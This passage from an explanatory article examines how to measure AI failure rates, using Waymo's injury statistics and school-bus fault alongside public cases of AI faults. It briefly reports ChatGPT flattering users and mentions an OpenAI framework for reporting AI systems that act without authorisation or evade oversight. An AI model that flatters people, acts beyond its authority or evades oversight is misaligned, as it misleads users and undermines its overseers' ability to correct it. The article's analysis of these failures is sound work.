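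Common harms take much less driving to measure than rare ones. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers. A company with Waymo's mileage can therefore meaningfully compare injury rates long before it can compare death rates.

The formula also holds only if the cars stay the same, but their software changes, as the school bus case shows. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August 2025 release, but those miles gave little warning of a fault that the release introduced. The new software was in wide use for about two months, or some 16 million miles at Waymo's pace. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would have been 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. Developers can use some evidence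 from earlier versions, but only by assuming that the new version behaves in much the same way, and it didn't around stopped school buses.

An average over all miles can also hide failures in rare situations. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often the cars pass stopped school buses, because a car can drive many miles without meeting one. That rate should be calculated per stopped bus the cars meet.

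### Which failures become cases

A failure rate can't be calculated from the counts in these cases. Austin recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes of stopped buses a year by drivers of all kinds, compared with 24 by Waymo cars in about five months. These figures don't show which group behaved better, because they don't include how often each met a stopped bus. The counts also vary by source. Claims Journal gives six Waymo violations for Atlanta's schools, while Education Week (2026) gives nine since May 2025.

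Reporting also depends on how visible a failure is. Austin had a camera on every bus, so a Waymo car that passed one was likely to be recorded. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to many users, and a mention of a goblin is easy to notice in an answer about tax. Suppose one fault happens 1,000 times a day and one user in 100 reports it. Another happens 100,000 times a day, but only one user in 100,000 reports it. Each day the company will receive ten reports of the first fault and one of the second, although the second is a hundred times as common. A fault that no user recognises will produce no reports. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to which faults are common, even if each one shows clearly how its own fault arose.

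Disclosure rules affect which cases outsiders can study. Waymo filed its account of the school bus fault under a federal regulation on vehicle defects, so its dates and explanation are public. OpenAI published its accounts of the flattery and the goblins voluntarily. Its September 2026 framework for reporting misalignment provides a more regular channel, but it covers behaviour such as acting without authorisation or evading oversight, so an unintentional error about garlic oil would probably fall outside it. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026), the first six reports all concern behaviour that came to light during training or evaluation, not through user complaints.
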